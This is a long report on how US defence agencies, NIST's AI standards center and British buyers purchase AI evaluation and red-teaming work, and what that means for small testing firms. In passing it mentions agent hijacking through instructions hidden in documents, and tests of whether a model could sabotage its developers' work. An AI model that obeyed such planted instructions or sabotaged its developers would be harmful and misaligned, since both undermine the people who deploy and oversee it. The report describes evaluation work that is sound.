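If the imaginary firm had won a prototype contract in July 2025, as Trail of Bits did, it would have learned three months later that Linchpin was to change its name and move. Its contract would end in January 2027. An Army office would have had to put the tool in its spending plan during 2026 to get new budget money by October 2027, while officials were sorting out who was responsible for what. Even then, the firm would have had to find $750,000 to pay salaries for the nine months in between. If no office had put the tool in its plan, the firm would have to wait at least another year or persuade a command to spend operating money.

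The firm could also lose people who understand its work. The Army planned for soldiers to try each prototype, but somebody has to find a unit, arrange access to the unit's models and read the results. A new manager may do this as well, or may prefer a tool that came with the new network. The firm may also have to repeat some of its security review if its tool moves to a different system.

Army programs meant to help firms at this stage also rely on a sponsor. The U.S. Army's *Army SBIR CATALYST Award Ignites New Era of Innovation and Collaboration* explains that an Army office must recommend a firm for CATALYST, which offers extra money for promising SBIR projects. The larger awards also require matching contributions from Army offices and from companies that integrate the technology. A firm that has just lost its sponsor would therefore struggle to qualify when it most needed the money.

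In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies also asked for a system that could test any contractor's AI and attack it automatically (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). They wanted it to give no vendor an advantage. A winner of an Army contest could have entered, but it would have had to compete again, with its Army prototype as little more than a reference.

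The Army also has a newer AI initiative, Project ARIA (unrelated to the firm that protested), which includes a "model armory" to deliver AI tools to soldiers. Those models will presumably need testing first. However, Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reports that the project grew out of a Pentagon exercise for executives from about 20 leading companies, which is unlikely to have included small testing firms.

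### One sponsor or several?

Naming a sponsor at the start was still a good idea. Linchpin's involvement probably helped make the topics realistic about classified networks and security approval, and it gave winners an office to approach, which the engineer's firm did not have. It is also unclear whether the reorganization lost any contest winner a sale. All four known contracts were still running a year later, and a sponsor with an unchanged name might have been just as slow to buy.

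The weakness was that Linchpin was a project, which the Army can easily rename or move while still needing to test its models. The Navy office behind Project AMMO would have needed monitoring for its mine-hunting drones even if the project had been renamed. The Army could have made its demand for testing more lasting by permanently requiring a test of every model before soldiers use it, and by making whichever office fields the models pay for the testing, so that a new manager would inherit both obligations.

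A firm could also look for a second sponsor, as Striveworks did with its platform. This is a lot of work for five people, since each office may want its own demonstrations, connections to its own systems and security paperwork. In the risk-management topic, the Army asked for tools that many kinds of unit could use, from program offices to soldiers in the field, which should make a second customer easier to serve.

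Winning more prizes is a poor substitute. Latent AI, a winner of xTechPrime in 2023 and a finalist in both xTechScalable contests, later came fourth in the Army's xTech AI Grand Challenge and won $75,000. R-DEX Systems, which makes software to detect unfamiliar data, reached the last 16 of the second xTechScalable contest and came sixth in the Grand Challenge, winning $25,000. For the imaginary firm, $75,000 would pay salaries for about four weeks.

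## The Pentagon's purchasing agreement with 79 AI testing vendors

The Army's contests paid small firms to develop testing tools but left them to find a buyer. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which DOD set up in 2018 to coordinate its work on AI, had already tried to make buying easier. In January 2022 it signed blanket purchase agreements, a form of pre-agreed supplier list, with 79 vendors of AI testing and opened the agreements to every federal agency. The ordering period ends on January 26, 2027. No order seems to be publicly documented, but the spending records are too incomplete to rule any out.

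### A longer list than JAIC planned

JAIC asked for offers on February 11, 2021. It expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements, according to *DOD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (Edwards, 2021). Offers were due in March, but the planned award date slipped to December, according to HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). It later slipped into 2022. By then DOD was putting JAIC under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which now manages the agreement.

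A spokesperson told Pomerleau, a reporter for C4ISRNET, that 44 of the vendors were small businesses and 35 were large. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists vendors including Lockheed Martin, IBM and Ernst & Young, many consultancies, and a few specialists such as Edge Case Research, which works on autonomous vehicle safety. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* lists Scale AI as a small business, though investors had valued the company at about $7 billion the year before.

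JAIC announced that each agreement was worth up to $15 million. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) instead applies the $15 million limit to each order and sets a ceiling of $249,548,124 for all orders together. Some publicity about the larger number was misleading, including GovConWire's *Scale AI Awarded $249M DOD BPA to Serve as Government-Wide AI Partner* (2022), because Scale AI was one of 79 vendors covered by that ceiling. If agencies had spent the entire ceiling and divided it equally, each vendor would have received about $630,000 a year, less than the imaginary five-person firm pays in salaries.

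A ceiling limits what agencies may spend but doesn't commit them to spending anything. The same kind of agreement is common for routine purchases. The National Institutes of Health uses one to book hotel and meeting rooms, and its *Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA) 2026-2027* (2025) makes the government liable only for purchases it authorizes.

Firms that missed the 2021 competition have had little chance to join. CDAO decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal year 2025, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. JAIC chose its vendors ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a firm founded since then to test chatbots would probably need a partner on the list. CalypsoAI, the testing firm that F5 later bought, took part from the start as a teammate of Noblis, which held the agreement, according to Noblis' *Test & Evaluation (T&E) for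 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)*.

### How an office places an order

Agencies can order almost any kind of help with testing AI, including data sets, test harnesses, analysis of a model's output, test plans and independent checks of an algorithm or a whole system. A vendor can supply an existing commercial tool, build a new one, connect it to the agency's systems, or run the tests itself.

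Suppose the command in the earlier example wants a firm to attack its AI assistant every month. Under CDAO's guide, the office that needs the work first describes it, researches the market, estimates the cost and finds the money. CDAO then takes four or five business days to check that the request fits the agreement. For anything above $3,500, the contracting officer must invite all 79 vendors to bid. The guide suggests giving them ten days, and a vendor that can't do the job is supposed to reply with a reason. The office compares the proposals on price and, if it wishes, technical merit. The contracting officer then signs an order with the winner.

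CDAO expected the process to take less than 90 days, according to its guide, *Test and Evaluation Services*. That is fast for defense contracting, partly because losing bidders have few ways to delay an order. According to the guide, they can take complaints to an ombudsman, but GAO hears protests only about DOD orders above $25 million, which is more than the agreement normally allows.

These rules give small firms some advantages. An agency can reserve an order for small businesses. It can also skip competition if the work follows logically from an earlier order that every vendor had a chance to win. A firm that did well in the first year might therefore keep the job without bidding again.

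But the agreement fits consultants better than firms selling software subscriptions. Vendors price their proposals by type of worker and number of hours. If an order requires new commercial software, the vendor must first look for it in DOD's existing software agreements, and an Army office needs a written statement that it isn't available there. That is a lot of paperwork for a $200,000 tool, especially when the office must also run a competition among 79 vendors.

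The office placing the order also has to pay for it, because JAIC's agreement came with no shared fund for testing.

### What the spending records show

HigherGov, a company that republishes federal contract data, reports in *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)* that agencies have committed a total of $0 through the agreement. That figure is probably worthless as evidence, because the site evidently doesn't add vendors' orders to the total. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) AI Data Readiness* also lists $0 for a sister agreement, which covers preparing data for AI, but the site's records for two vendors on that agreement show about $7.5 million for Black Cape and $12.7 million for Bytecubed.

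The records for individual vendors are more informative. Scale AI's showed no orders as of June 2026, more than four years after the company announced its place on the list. HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0016* showed none for BCMC, a small consultancy in Virginia, as of August 2025. Each record also lists "0%" of the $249 million ceiling as used. The percentages on the sister agreement match what each vendor received by itself, so this figure covers only the individual vendor, not all 79.

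Two vendors had apparently sold nothing through the agreement, though an order could be missing from a vendor's record if a contracting officer filed it incorrectly. It is unclear whether the other 77 had sold anything. CDAO should have a better count, because its guide tells buyers to report each order, including the winner, the price, the number of vendors that didn't bid and the time the award took. Publishing those reports would show how many vendors had made sales and whether small firms had competed.

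### Testing that DOD bought in other ways

DOD also paid for AI testing outside the agreement. In August 2022, seven months after the agreement opened, the Army gave MORSE, one of the 79 vendors, a separate contract for advanced testing of AI and machine learning. It was worth $44,890,537, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award*, or 18 percent of the agreement's ceiling. The Army used a broad agency announcement, an open invitation to propose research, according to the notice reprinted by SAM Daily (2022). The agreement would have been a poor fit because the contract was three times the limit for a single order. The Army was also spending research money and wanted new methods, which are hard to specify in a request to 79 vendors.

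CDAO got help with its own AI assurance work through AI Talent 2.0, another of its purchasing agreements, which provides AI experts from small businesses. The award notice *AI Talent 2.0 BOA Assessment & Assurance SETA Support* (2024) records a $4.8 million order to HelloGov in February 2024, and *AI Talent 2.0 BOA* (2024) records one for almost $1.5 million to Greystones Consulting Group that September. Neither firm is among the 79 testing vendors. The orders bought engineering and technical support for CDAO's staff, so the testing vendors didn't really lose sales to them. They show that CDAO was willing to order from small firms through this kind of agreement when it had the money and knew what it wanted.

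In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit sought a system to test any contractor's AI, a project that DefenseScoop identifies as MYSTIC DEPOT. It used a commercial solutions opening, as Project AMMO had, so firms outside the 79-vendor list could compete.

### JATIC: testing software that DOD shares

CDAO also paid firms to develop testing software that offices across DOD could share. In November 2022 it invited companies to build prototypes for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) reports that CDAO wanted software to test models that classify images or detect objects in them.

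The aim was to keep each program from writing its own tools. *CDAO JATIC*, from the software company Kitware, describes defense testing as fragmented, with little assurance that one program's software will work with another's. Kitware contributed two toolkits. One shows which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. The other, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images in ways that might occur in real use to find when the model starts making mistakes.

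Another JATIC tool, DataEval, examines the data. According to OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools*, it can detect statistical differences between the training data and the data a model receives in operation, much as Fiddler's monitor did for the Navy. It also looks for accidental patterns that a model could rely on. For example, if most of the tank photographs in a training set were taken in snow, a model might learn to recognize snow instead of tanks. DataEval also estimates the lowest error any model could achieve on a given data set. An office could use that estimate to see that it needs better photographs before it pays for a better model.

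MORSE built a tool that turns test results into standard PowerPoint reports, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). These reports may be important because the officials who approve an AI system will often see only the slides. CDAO also offers a ready-made platform called RAVEN for offices that have nowhere to run the tools. In August 2023, MetroStar and Quansight won a JATIC contract with a one-year base period, according to MetroStar's announcement, which did not give the contract's value (Wade, 2023).

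JATIC avoids several obstacles that stopped the imaginary firm. CDAO has already paid for the software, so an office can try it without a new purchase or a place in the five-year plan. The office still needs security approval and people who can run the tests. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* recommends JATIC to DOD offices, though CDAO doesn't appear to have published how many use it.

The effect on small firms is mixed. CDAO pays the developers, and they might later earn money by adapting the tools for particular users. But at least some of the software is open source, so it can't earn much from licenses, and a firm outside the program has to persuade offices to pay for a better tool than the free ones. This should be easier for a firm that sells a tool for red-teaming language models than for one that tests image recognition, where JATIC began.

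### Tradewinds: buying from a video

The Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, the video catalog the Navy used for its 2026 contract with Domino, gives small firms a more direct way to reach buyers. CDAO's *Acquisition*, a set of slides for industry, says that acceptance into the catalog satisfies the competition rules for both ordinary contracts and prototype agreements. A DOD office that likes a firm's video can call the firm and negotiate a price without inviting other firms to compete, and there is no funding ceiling. CDAO says an award takes 30 days or more.

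The catalog would be much better for the imaginary firm than the 79-vendor agreement, because new firms can apply, one video can lead to sales to several offices, and the engineer could point the contracting officer to a product that is already eligible. But it provides a weaker comparison between products, because CDAO's assessors do not narrow it to the best tool of each kind. Two red-teaming firms could both get in without anyone learning which finds more weaknesses.

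CDAO has shown it can move quickly with small firms. In late 2022 it tried a fast prototype competition through the Tradewinds portal and signed a contract in 47 days. From 14 submissions, it chose Useful Fiction, a company run by the novelists Peter W. Singer and August Cole, to help promote the use of AI in DOD. Buying testing software would normally take longer, partly because someone has to approve it for use on a network.

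The marketplace's published sales total for fiscal year 2024 covers all types of AI and data products. It doesn't show the number of purchases or how much of the money went to small firms.

### Was there enough demand?

In December 2024, CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit announced $40 million in SBIR funding for generative AI. They had less than ten months to make awards before the program's authority expired. It isn't clear how much of the money reached small firms, or whether any of it paid for testing. The following summer, CDAO gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, for a combined maximum of 20 times the SBIR funding.

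Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She objected that proper testing and risk assessment usually take far longer than DOD had allowed for these contracts. She also pointed out that DOD had recently halved the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of major weapons independently of the people buying them. Khlaaf took the cut as a sign that DOD wanted to adopt AI faster without the checks it had relied on since the 1980s. She argued that the companies' models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military systems, and noted that xAI's Grok had praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions.

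In the May 2025 memo that ordered the cuts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work in the office, beyond what the law required, and that this work hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Some duplication is plausible, because the military services have their own test organizations. But those organizations belong to the services whose weapons they test, which is a good reason to have an independent office review their results.

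Khlaaf's point about the four contracts is harder to judge. She accepts that experiments may not need full testing, and a contract to develop uses for a model doesn't by itself put the model into a critical system. But an experimental use could become routine before anyone schedules the tests, and a smaller testing office is less likely to notice.

The agreement seems to have had few potential customers that ran an AI system, had operating money to spare and were required to have the system tested by someone else. The cuts can't explain a shortage of orders before 2025, since the agreement had by then been open for more than three years. Lack of interest in testing doesn't explain it either, given what DOD spent on MORSE and JATIC. Civilian agencies, including the AI standards center at NIST, could have supplied some of the demand, because the agreement is open to them too.

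The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could have created more such customers by requiring tests that program offices then had to buy. With half the staff, the office can require fewer tests. It might also buy automated tools to save labor, which would help the firms that make them, but it would need funding to do so.

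## How the US AI standards center buys evaluations

The 79 vendors on the Pentagon's list had to wait for other offices to decide that they needed tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by contrast, needs tests for its own work evaluating powerful AI models for national security risks. In 2025 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranged two purchases of test development for CAISI. Both appear to have paid mostly for experts' time, and few small AI testing firms could realistically have won either.

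### A center with a new name

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term covers the same technology, and agencies don't have to revise existing contracts. NIST now calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its agreements still use the name CAISI.

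CAISI's staff test how well models can hack computers and whether they could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They also assess foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, one team attacks AI agents by hand and automatically, and studies "agent hijacking", in which an attacker takes control of an agent, for example with instructions hidden in a document. The imaginary five-person firm's red-teaming tool looks for the same weakness, so CAISI could be a customer or a competitor.

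CAISI can be a better customer than the engineer's command because the people who want a test will also run it, so they don't have to persuade a separate program office to adopt it. But they can also write tests themselves. In a job notice, NIST sought staff to evaluate biological AI models, choose benchmarks and build custom tools. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, which might leave more work for contractors or might just mean money was short.

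### Five suppliers of chemical and biological tests

On April 2, 2025, NIST announced that it wanted outside help assessing what the most advanced models can do in chemistry and biology. It first asked for responses by April 23, then moved the deadline to May 9 and eventually to June 17 as it answered bidders' questions and changed the description of the work. The purchase needed approvals under the administration's cost-cutting order, and *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (NIST, 2025) stated that NIST would not cover bidders' costs if it had to cancel.

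NIST chose five suppliers on August 14, 134 days after the first notice, and signed a basic ordering agreement with each. Like the Pentagon's agreements with its 79 vendors, these don't commit the government to placing any orders. The arrangement suits a buyer that expects to need biology tests but doesn't yet know which ones. The agreements ran for one year, and NIST could extend them for up to four more.

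NIST used a simplified procedure for buying commercial services, with full and open competition and nothing reserved for small businesses. NIST named these winners:

- Battelle, a large nonprofit research organization
- Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms
- Frontier Design Group, a consultancy in Alexandria, Virginia
- SecureBio, a nonprofit in Massachusetts that works on biological risks
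- Signature Science, a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute

Frontier Design Group is probably the only one that could qualify as a small business, because federal size rules exclude nonprofits and count a parent organization's revenue. Still, open competition helped at least one small specialist, SecureBio, which could not have entered SBIR because it is a nonprofit.

The award notice gives a total ceiling of $3 million. If the five suppliers share that over five years, it averages $120,000 a year each, less than the salary of one employee at the imaginary firm. However, Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* lists a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone, so each supplier may have its own ceiling.

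SecureBio received an order for about $332,000 on October 17, 2025, two months after signing. That would pay the hypothetical firm's salaries for about four months. The public record shows no orders for the vendors on the Pentagon's much longer list.

The imaginary firm would have had little chance in this competition without a biologist or chemist on staff. It might have done better competing to supply the tests of software engineering and AI research that NIST was also considering buying in March 2025. These would measure, for example, whether a model can run experiments on other models or sabotage its developers' work. NIST (2025) asked interested firms for evidence that they had already assessed frontier models and had technical staff with three to five years of AI experience. Experience in assessing AI for procurement didn't count, so a firm that had only tested pension chatbots for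 agencies would have struggled to qualify.

### A small-business competition open to three firms

The second purchase was for tasks that measure how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. In September 2025 NIST placed a one-year order worth up to $2,095,338 with Analygence, a small business in Maryland. HigherGov reports that NIST reserved the competition for small businesses and received two bids.

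Most small businesses could not bid for the order because NIST placed it through its Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services contract (CAPSS), and only firms that already held a place on that contract could compete. Cooper (2023) reported that Analygence, CyberESI and Electrosoft won the three places in December 2023. OrangeSlices AI lists 14 bidders for them. The eligible bidders were therefore set almost two years before NIST ordered the AI work, so a testing firm founded in 2024 could not bid.

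CAPSS is a five-year contract for general cybersecurity work, worth up to $125 million in total. NIST gives the firms on it a "fair opportunity" to compete for each order. While planning the contract, NIST asked companies to comment on five sample jobs, including software development, support for cybersecurity education and validation of encryption products. None was specifically about testing AI models. An earlier order to one of the three firms, worth about $1.75 million, was for cybersecurity analysis and email support, according to NIST (2024).

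This shortcut was still sensible in some ways, because writing a good hacking test requires people who understand hacking, and NIST already had a contract with firms that employ them. But NIST had chosen those firms for other work, and it could not learn from two bids whether a specialist in AI testing would have written better tasks or charged less.

A specialist could have joined as a subcontractor. When a competition is reserved for small businesses, the winner of a service contract usually can't pay more than half of the money to firms that aren't small, but payments to other small firms don't count toward that limit. HigherGov lists no subcontracts on Analygence's order.

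### Paying for labor, getting a reusable test

NIST pays for Analygence's order by the hour, at an agreed rate for each type of worker. HigherGov estimates that the order supports about 13 full-time staff. At the order's maximum value, that comes to about $161,000 per person for the year.

NIST is paying for labor, but it ends up with something close to an AI evaluation tool, because the resulting tasks can be reused. A cyber task, for example, might consist of a deliberately flawed server, an instruction to break into it, and a program that checks whether the model has found a hidden file. Once experts have written the task and confirmed that it can be solved, CAISI can run it on every new model for little more than the cost of computing.

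Labor-hour pricing suits consultancies better than software firms. If the imaginary firm had a program that could write a hundred good tasks overnight, it would earn only a few hours' pay for them. It would earn more from a fixed price per task or a yearly license.

Some chemical and biological testing is much harder to reuse. Signature Science (2025) offers uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves what people can do. In a controlled laboratory, novice scientists use a model while researchers assess whether it lets them work at an expert's level. The firm also has weapons experts question models while posing as malicious users. Both methods take people's time again for each new model, whereas CAISI can rerun a set of written questions. In November 2026, NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. A common method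 could make these studies easier for smaller firms to offer, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of the laboratory.

CAISI also has reason to buy tests before it needs them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The first notice for the chemical and biological agreements came more than six months before SecureBio received its order. A new test bought on that schedule would arrive long after the model's release, so a firm with finished software should have an advantage over one that still has to write it.

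Who owns the finished tests depends on the terms of each contract, which the award notices don't include. NIST treated both purchases as commercial, and agencies generally accept a commercial supplier's usual license unless the contract provides otherwise. By contrast, under the standard clause for ordinary federal contracts, the government gets unlimited rights in data first produced with its money, so it could give the tests to another agency or pay a competing firm to extend them.

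A testing firm may want to sell similar tests to AI developers, while CAISI needs to keep its questions secret, so the firm should settle what it can reuse before it starts work. It should also list the software it brings to the job, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the government paid to develop. The firm would not get the 20 years of data protection that comes with an SBIR award.

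### ObjectSecurity's SBIR contract

NIST also runs an SBIR program. In August 2025, ObjectSecurity (2025), a San Diego company, announced a Phase I contract on the topic "AI User Trust". The project aims to make language models' answers easier to explain and moderate.

ObjectSecurity planned to study which internal parts of a model contribute most to an answer, partly using conductance, which estimates how much of an input's influence on the output passes through a particular part of the network. The company wanted to present the results so that non-specialists could understand them. For example, an official might learn that a benefits chatbot had based a refusal on the applicant's address instead of their income. The project was to end with a proof of concept.

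ObjectSecurity announced the contract before it had results to report, so it is unclear whether the method worked or led to a Phase II award. If Phase I lasted the usual six months, it ended around February 2026, during the SBIR program's lapse. ObjectSecurity could probably wait longer for the program to resume than a firm that depended on the grant, because it already sold FortiLayer, software for checking AI models, and had over 20 years of experience with federal customers.

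CAISI could buy the product through a Phase III award, but the announcement mentions no role for CAISI and no commitment by NIST to use what the company develops. A method that examines a model's internals would also be hard to use on the commercial models CAISI tests unless their developers gave it access to those internals.

### Working with CAISI without being paid

CAISI can work with an outside organization without buying anything. In March 2026 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for working with confidential data. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA partner's work, but not money.

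The center and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate AI when the model, the test or the underlying data must stay secret. OpenMined's main program, PySyft, lets a researcher send a calculation to the place where data is stored and get back only an approved result. A hospital could test a medical model on its patients' records this way without handing the records over. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on productivity (*Announcement*, 2026).

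OpenMined gives its software away, so it benefits if a standard encourages more people to use that software. A commercial firm has to weigh the cost more carefully. Lending CAISI one engineer for a year would cost the imaginary firm $200,000, a fifth of its payroll. In return, the firm could learn how CAISI judges tests, improve its tool and gain a reference that other customers would respect. It might also help shape a standard that its product already meets.

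But a CRADA would not entitle the firm to a contract. It doesn't provide the exemption from competition that comes with SBIR work, so the firm would normally have to bid if CAISI later wanted to buy the tool. Rivals could read any resulting guidance and build similar products. Helping too much might even hurt the firm's chances, because federal conflict-of-interest rules can bar a company from bidding on a contract if it helped write the requirements. The firm would be wise to agree in advance on which results will be public, and to keep the project short.

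The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium is easier to join. It has had about 280 members, and in 2026 NIST invited more to apply. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists six working groups, including one on evaluation methods and another on chemical and biological security. Members may hear early about new standards. However, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no records of the group's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard for a firm to judge whether joining is worth the time. Membership is also weak evidence of a firm's quality, because NIST accepts new members on a first-come, first-served basis.

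AI developers have a different kind of unpaid agreement with CAISI. They let it test their models before release, and often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed so that it can see what the models can do. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

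These agreements give CAISI more models to test, and so more use for good tests, but they don't provide money to buy those tests. They could also widen the gap in model access between CAISI and private testers. A small firm usually sees a model only after release and with safeguards in place, so it can't easily check whether its test works on the version CAISI will receive. CAISI's duties include making voluntary agreements with evaluators as well as developers, which might offer a way around this problem.

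### Testing AI for other agencies

Most agencies want to know whether an AI assistant summarizes a letter correctly or leaks personal data, and have little use for a test of whether a model could help make a nerve agent. CAISI began helping agencies with these everyday evaluations in March 2026 through an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GSA runs USAi, a platform launched in 2025 where agencies can try and compare AI models.

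Under an agreement with GSA, CAISI supplies testing tools and advice, and helps GSA choose benchmarks and run tests in real federal work. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agreement also covers guidelines for checking a system before use and tools for measuring its performance afterward. The two agencies plan to write checklists that others can use. GSA expects this to lower costs and avoid duplicated effort.

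This could help or hurt small firms. An agency that learns from a checklist to test for hidden instructions may look for a red-teaming tool, or it may decide that the free tools on USAi are good enough. If a firm sells a test to CAISI under a contract that allows sharing, agencies across the government could use the test without buying it. The firm should therefore charge more for a license that covers every agency than for one that covers only CAISI.

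GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate AI it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, GSA did not answer questions about how it would score models or whether it would publish the results. The clause would make testing easier because vendors could not refuse it, but it would not require agencies to hire anyone to do it.

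### Do federal rules create paying customers?

The main requirement for civilian agencies to test AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It orders agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterward. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it wouldn't cover the command's AI assistant in the earlier example.

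A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases of AI and tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they buy. Together, the two memoranda help a testing firm argue that an agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can still send it questions and check the answers, as many AI evaluation tools do.

Neither memorandum set aside money for testing or required agencies to hire an outside tester. An agency can use its own staff, rely partly on the vendor's results, or borrow methods from CAISI. It can also avoid the testing requirement by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Most office chatbots probably aren't, because they don't make decisions about people, though they can give wrong information.

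The rules probably create some paid work, but nobody appears to have measured how much. A small firm's best prospect would be an agency that already uses AI to help decide benefit claims, has money in the system's operating budget, and has no staff who can test the system. Even then, the company that runs the system could offer to add testing to its existing contract, which would be easier for the agency than starting a new purchase.

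## British and European purchases of AI evaluation work

The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has signed larger contracts for outside evaluation work than CAISI has, and small organizations have won some of the largest. Britain's Ministry of Defence has started choosing AI suppliers using a testing platform built with Advai, a small London firm that received its first government research money in 2020. British law gives such firms nothing as strong as SBIR Phase III. European Union buyers who fund several competing prototypes normally have to hold another competition before buying one.

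### When a British buyer can skip competition

The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on February 24, 2025, according to Ashurst's *Procurement Act 2023*. Public bodies normally have to hold a competition for contracts above certain values. Schedule 5 of the act lists the exceptions that allow a direct award, the British term for a sole-source award. Three of these exceptions could apply to an AI testing tool.

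One exception covers prototypes and other new products that a supplier develops at the buyer's request, for instance to test whether they suit the buyer's needs. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain set to award AI military decision support contract*, the Ministry of Defence planned to use it in 2026 for three months of work on AI decision support by Defence Holdings, worth just under £227,000. A British engineer in the same position as the one above could use it to pay for adapting a red-teaming tool to the command's AI assistant and trying the tool out. But the exception doesn't cover routine use afterward, and it might not cover even the trial if the firm offered only the subscription it already sells to banks.

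Another exception applies when only one supplier can do the work, for technical reasons or because it holds exclusive rights, and the buyer has no reasonable alternative. Every software firm owns the copyright in its own code, so copyright alone can't justify the exception. If a rival's tool would also find hidden instructions in documents, the buyer has an alternative.

The nearest equivalent to Phase III is the exception for repeat purchases. A buyer can give its existing supplier a new contract for similar goods or services within five years of the original award, if it awarded the original contract by competition. The original tender documents must have said that the buyer might do this, so it is too late to raise the possibility after a successful trial. A government discussion paper, *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, encourages officials to plan for it.

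Unlike Phase III, this exception has a deadline and covers only the original buyer, and it gives the firm no claim to preference.

The official guidance *Direct award* adds that a buyer may still be able to hold a quick, informal competition even when the law doesn't require one. This is good advice for AI testing, because running two red-teaming tools against the same chatbot for a week would cost little and show whether the preferred one finds more weaknesses.

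Small purchases are easier because the ministry normally has to hold an open competition only for contracts above a certain value. The Defence Holdings contract was below that value, and a one-year subscription costing $200,000 (roughly £150,000) would be too. For the imaginary five-person firm, the competition rules might therefore be less of an obstacle in Britain than finding a government office with the money.

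### Contracts for Innovation

Britain's staged research program began in 2005 as the Small Business Research Initiative (SBRI), modeled on the American one. In May 2024 it became Contracts for Innovation, partly because it was never limited to small businesses. Universities, charities and large companies can also apply, and the government pays the full cost of the research, according to *Small Business Research Initiative announces new name*, published by UKRI, the national research funding body. Innovate UK, which is part of UKRI, helps other public bodies run the competitions.

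The sums vary widely. In an older competition on heating, described in Innovate UK's *SBRI*, up to 20 winners could get £22,000 each for a three-month feasibility study. Only those winners could enter the second stage, in which up to five could get as much as £1.5 million to build a prototype and test it in real conditions over 18 months. A more recent competition, for laboratory models that predict how drugs affect people, offered up to £200,000 for a feasibility study lasting up to nine months (Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation*).

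At about $1.30 to the pound, the smaller feasibility contract would cover the imaginary firm's salaries for less than two weeks, and the larger one would cover them for at most three months. The prototype contract would cover them for roughly the length of the project.

Completing the second stage successfully does not entitle a firm to a purchase. A 2026 health innovation call required products that could be used across the public sector throughout the UK, but Innovate UK Business Connect's *AHG FAQs* (2026) similarly stated that nobody was obliged to buy the finished product.

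The firm may not be able to use the exception for repeat purchases. That exception applies only if the buyer awarded the original contract under the Procurement Act's own competitive procedure, and research contracts can be exempt from the act. A firm that beat 15 others to a £1.5 million prototype contract could therefore have to bid again to sell the result.

*Leveraging Public Procurement to Grow the Innovation Economy*, an independent review of the program, proposed a third phase that would pay for pilot purchases and trials in daily operations. A newer £180 million program, intended to make the government an early customer for small British AI companies, does something similar. The government announced the first two contracts on December 2, 2026. The winners test their technology in real settings and keep the intellectual property.

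Neither winner sells evaluation tools. Arondite got £3.1 million to make it easier for the armed forces to swap one AI model for another, and Doubleword got £2 million to make models cheaper to run. Arondite already had military users and 80 employees, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Its project could still create work for testing firms, because somebody should check each new model before the armed forces switch to it. The next round opens on December 7.

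### Advai's path from research to the AI Model Arena

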